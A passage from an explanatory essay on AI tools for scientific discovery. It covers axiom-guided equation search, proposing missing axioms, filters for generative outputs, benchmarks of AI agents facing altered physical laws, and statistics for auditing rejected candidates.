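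The same rule works inside an equation search. Description length is measured in natural logarithms, so starting odds of 1 to 1,000 add a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units. With 20 data points, halving a formula's typical error saves about 14 units, which would outweigh the penalty. Formulas that break a law as secure as "no gas at zero pressure" therefore need much lower starting odds, such as 1 to a billion, which adds a penalty of about 21 units. The penalty should be smaller for breaking a rule that rests only on past examples.

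### Outputs between known clusters

Generative models raise the same problem on a larger scale. An output between known clusters may be an error or a discovery, so Rathkopf objects to filters, such as the variance filter for diffusion models, that discard these outputs. Rathkopf adds that if every departure from the training data counted as a hallucination, so would every genuine discovery, and the filter would remove nearly all of these discoveries.

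The stronger claim goes too far, because a discovery can be new without falling in a gap. The GNoME crystals that two critics chose at random all had the basic structure of a known crystal, and nearly all the confirmed hits in a drug-screening contest contained a familiar chemical group. A filter that removes only outputs in gaps would keep most discoveries of this kind.

The weaker claim holds up better. Suppose 10,000 outputs lie in gaps and 10 of them are real.

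| Filter | Outputs that pass | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 95 percent of everything in a gap | 500 | 0.5 on average |
| Uses theory, passing 80 percent of real outputs and 5 percent of wrong ones | About 508 | 8 |

Both filters leave about the same number of tests to run, but the first discards nearly all the discoveries because rarity doesn't distinguish a real output in a gap from a wrong one. If nothing in the gaps is real, as in the test images where the rules forbid two squares, the first filter loses no discoveries.

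Rathkopf prefers theoretical constraints and confidence scores. The evidence for physical rules comes largely from different measurements than the training data, so a structure that fits both the rules and the data has two kinds of support. Rathkopf illustrates confidence scores with GenCast, a weather model that produces many forecasts from different random starting points. The spread of these forecasts was close to their error on average, so forecasters can treat a wide spread as a warning.

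GenCast's developers could check this against thousands of past days of weather, but nobody has a comparable record for outputs that fall in gaps in the theory. Theoretical constraints can also be wrong, and some are hard to notice. GNoME and MatterGen both describe a crystal by its repeating unit, so neither can propose a quasicrystal, which has no repeating unit.

### Comparing two sets of axioms

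If scientists suspect that an axiom is wrong, they can compare the theory with a rival version. Cornelio and colleagues did this with AI-Descartes, which tests fitted formulas against axioms. Using atomic-clock measurements of how much a moving clock slows down, they compared Einstein's axioms with a "Newtonian" set, under which the clock doesn't slow down.

The search did not find Einstein's formula, which is almost identical to simpler ones at everyday speeds. One formula it did find was

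y = -0.00563v²

where v is the speed in metres per second and y is the change in the clock's rate, in parts in 10^15. At low speeds, Einstein's axioms imply about -0.00556v². The prover confirmed that the fitted formula stays within 2 percent of Einstein's from 37 metres per second up to 100 million, a third of the speed of light. The Newtonian axioms imply that y is always 0, but at 37 metres per second the formula gives -7.7. None of the four formulas the team tested was compatible with the Newtonian axioms, even within the range of the data.

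In such a simple case, anyone could compare the measured slowing with zero. The method is more useful when the axioms involve unmeasured quantities and nobody can easily work out what they predict. But it ranks only the sets of axioms that someone supplies.

AI-Hilbert, which uses data and axioms together during the search, made the same choice in a single calculation. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it both the relativistic axiom and the Newtonian one and required it to leave one out. In about six seconds, it dropped the Newtonian axiom and returned

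c²f² = f₀²(c² - v²)

where c is the speed of light and f and f₀ are the frequencies of the moving and stationary clocks. This is Einstein's formula. The team had told the program which two axioms were in conflict, though, and in a real dispute the faulty one could be anywhere in the theory.

### Finding a law with axioms missing

A theory can also be correct but incomplete, and data can then make up for a missing axiom. Cory-Wright's team removed axioms from the Kepler problem and gave AI-Hilbert simulated, noiseless measurements of two orbiting bodies.

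| Axioms supplied | Data points needed to recover Kepler's law |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 |
| All except the centre-of-mass axiom, m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ | 46 |
| None | 71 |

With too few data points, the program returned a wrong formula that fitted them almost perfectly. It switched abruptly to exactly the right formula once it had enough points.

The four remaining axioms in the second case saved only 25 measurements. The team attributes this to the missing part of the proof, the centre-of-mass axiom times its multiplier, being about as complicated as Kepler's law itself. Removing a different axiom might therefore give a very different number. Real data would also be noisy and often scarcer. The earlier test on real binary stars, for example, had only four pairs.

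### Proposing the missing axiom

When data have established a law that a theory's axioms can't explain, the program described in *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) proposes the missing axiom. Logicians call this abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. The axioms and the law must all be polynomial equations.

In the team's main example, the program knows Kepler's law and four axioms but not the law of gravity. In the notation used earlier, with τ for the orbital period divided by 2π, the four axioms are

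F_c = m₂d₂w², F_g = F_c, wτ = 1, m₁d₁ = m₂d₂

The program then works in three steps:

1. It combines the four axioms with Kepler's law and considers every set of values that satisfies all five equations.
2. It splits these solutions into the simplest possible pieces, just as the solutions of xy = 0 split into the lines x = 0 and y = 0. Here there are four pieces. In three of them, at least one mass is zero and so are the forces. The fourth contains the real orbits, and the program describes it with ten equations.
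3. It adds each equation in turn to the four axioms, eliminates the unmeasured quantities and checks whether Kepler's law follows.

The program returned one equation,

F_g(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₁m₂

which is Newton's law of gravity. A short calculation shows where it comes from. With the centre-of-mass axiom, Kepler's law becomes

Gm₁m₂τ² = m₂d₂(d₁ + d₂)²

Multiplying both sides by w² and using wτ = 1 gives

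Gm₁m₂ = m₂d₂w²(d₁ + d₂)² = F_c(d₁ + d₂)² = F_g(d₁ + d₂)²

Another of the ten equations, d₁(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₂τ², also implies Kepler's law, but it is only that law divided by m₁ and has no force term. The program avoids such answers by keeping only candidates that lead to exactly the law in question and nothing stronger.

The team removed each of the 55 axioms in nine physical theories, one at a time, and the program recovered 53, usually within seconds. When the team removed two or three axioms at once, the program succeeded in 37 of 100 cases. In some of these successes, it merged several facts into one equation. For example, it returned F_gτ² = m₂d₂ in place of the balance of forces and the definition of the period.

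The answer isn't always unique. When the team removed wτ = 1, the program also proposed wτ = -1, because Kepler's law contains only the square of τ. A physicist can easily reject a negative period, but the right choice may be much less obvious when the complete theory is unknown.

Srivastava and colleagues mention an open problem of this kind, in which standard models of the Big Bang predict about three times as much lithium as astronomers observe. The models may lack something, or old stars may have destroyed some of the lithium. A program cannot determine which explanation is correct by algebra alone.

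### Explanations for things that don't exist

A program that can explain any law can also explain a false one. Suppose bad data led a search program to

Gm₁m₂τ² = m₂d₂(d₁ + d₂)³

The same calculation now gives F_g(d₁ + d₂)³ = Gm₁m₂, so gravity would weaken with the cube of the distance. The false law then follows from the revised theory and passes every consistency check.

People also propose explanations for anomalies that turn out to be errors or chance. Physicists wrote more than a hundred papers on the faster-than-light neutrinos, many of them proposing explanations, before anyone announced the loose cable. In December 2015, two experiments at CERN reported a small excess of pairs of photons that hinted at a new particle. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on it in eight months, before more data showed it was a chance fluctuation.

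The best protection is to test the new axiom on something that played no part in producing it. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 1/3,600 of a falling apple's. Astronomers do find 0.0027 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on the ground. The cube law predicts an acceleration 60 times too small. If a revised axiom makes no new testable prediction, the fact that it explains the original result is only weak evidence for it.

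### AI systems and unfamiliar laws

Language models learn established theories from their training data, so they might favour a familiar law even when the evidence is against it. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests this with Synthetic Universes, a set of simulated worlds in which some familiar laws are slightly different. An agent based on Claude Code receives measurements with neutral names and must report the law. A program then checks separately whether the reported law predicts new motion and whether it has the right form.

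| Altered law | Predicted well | Right law |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity proportional to 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r² | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag proportional to v^1.6 instead of v | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring force proportional to x^1.3 instead of x | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum with an extra term | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other kinds of world | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In one drag trial, the agent's own fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it chose the familiar linear drag law because that was simpler. The wrong law still predicted well enough to pass. With gravity, the agent usually abandoned the familiar law, in one trial because the orbit's long axis kept turning, whereas under an inverse-square law it stays fixed. With an exponent of 2.3, the axis of a nearly circular orbit turns by about 70 degrees on each circuit, which is very strong evidence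 against the inverse-square law. Most of the agent's replacement gravity laws still failed the prediction test, probably because small errors in the constants build up over several orbits.

The spring results may also reflect weak evidence. At a single swing size, the altered spring moves much like an ordinary one, and doubling the swing shortens its period by only about 10 percent. Chauhan had not finished checking whether the data could distinguish the laws. Only 22 of the 60 planned trials had been graded, and two of those used the familiar laws. The agent got both right, but two trials are too few to show that familiarity caused the failures, and Chauhan doesn't claim that it did.

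*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that fade quickly with distance, forces that change over time, and invisible particles. A model chooses its own experiments, placing test particles and observing their motion with 5 percent noise, and then submits a program and a written explanation. It passes only if its predictions are accurate and another language model grades its explanation as nearly perfect.

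Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models, passing 26 percent of the worlds with one attempt and 50 percent with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22 and 36 percent. Stronger models have since overtaken both. The two models failed most consistently in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles or extra dimensions. A model can't find a force law that fully describes such a world until it infers that something is missing, and incomplete theories are hard to repair for the same reason.

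GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept improving up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. Models are told that the benchmark's laws may differ from our own, so the benchmark tests whether they can find an unfamiliar law more than whether they will doubt a familiar one without prompting. On the latter, the team cites Ríos-García and colleagues' analysis of AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 percent.

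### The exchange rate between discovery and hallucination

Training a model to stay closer to known facts would reduce hallucinations, but it could also reduce discoveries. One team has derived an exchange rate between the two. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. Let γ be the average probability that a statement the model generates from this frontier is true. Then

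expected discoveries / expected hallucinations = γ / (1 - γ)

The model produces one discovery per hallucination if γ is 50 percent, and one for every nine hallucinations if γ is 10 percent. A model can reach nine discoveries per hallucination by proposing only statements that are 90 percent likely to be true, but most of these will be small steps from what people already know.

The formula simply converts the base rate γ into odds, γ/(1 - γ). The important part is its assumption that the training data can't settle which frontier statements are true. If so, a model that relies only on those data can't keep the discoveries and drop the hallucinations, but an outside check can. A screen that passes 80 percent of true candidates and 5 percent of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 16, which changes the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations from 1:9 to 16:9.

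The team also trained models to propose chemical formulas, varying the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. Raising that share led to more discoveries and, in a test on unseen materials from the same database as the training data, more hallucinations. A formula counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a database entry, so a real compound missing from the database would have counted as a hallucination. The experiment supports the claim that discoveries and hallucinations rise together, but it can't show how many hallucinations come with each discovery of a material that someone could make.

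### Auditing the rejects

Checking a screen against published results has the same weakness. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, points out that many papers contain errors. If a benchmark asks an AI system to reproduce a paper's result and the system correctly gets a different one, the benchmark marks it wrong. A benchmark that uses papers with planted errors also marks the system wrong if it finds a real error instead of the planted one. Such benchmarks would reward a screen for repeating the literature's mistakes.

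A laboratory can measure its false negatives by testing a random sample of the candidates it rejected. If a share p of the rejects is true, the chance that none of 60 tested rejects is true is (1 - p)^60, which equals 5 percent when p is about 4.9 percent. So if all 60 fail, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of its rejects are true. For n tests without a success, the upper limit on that share is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

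That result justifies continuing to reject these candidates if the threshold for a test is 5 percent, but it doesn't show that the screen loses few discoveries. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, the screen rejected 9,425, of which 20 were true. An audit of 60 rejects would probably find none of the 20, and its upper limit would allow for about 460 true candidates among the rejects. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, the laboratory would need to test about 1,300 rejects, at a cost of $13 million.

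A laboratory can learn more from an audit by grouping the rejects by why they were rejected. Candidates that fit the data well but contradict a theory belong in their own group, because these are the ones a faulty theory would wrongly reject. Suppose this group has 600 candidates. If 60 chosen at random all fail when tested, the group probably contains fewer than 30 true candidates. If one of the 60 succeeds, the best estimate is 10, though the 95 percent interval runs from 1 to more than 50.

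Researchers have to choose the rejects in each group at random, because testing only the most promising ones would teach them little about the rest. At $10,000 a test, an audit of 60 rejects costs $600,000, but a laboratory can spread the cost by reserving one test in 20 for rejects. It would then complete an audit every 1,200 tests.

The test must also be independent of the rule being checked. Software that fits X-ray patterns only to repeating structures would fail to confirm a quasicrystal, however many rejected candidates the laboratory made and measured. When an audit finds a true candidate, the laboratory can look up which rule rejected it and correct that rule or reduce its weight. Crystallographers corrected their rule in 1992, when the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal from a solid with a repeating structure to one that produces sharp diffraction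 spots.
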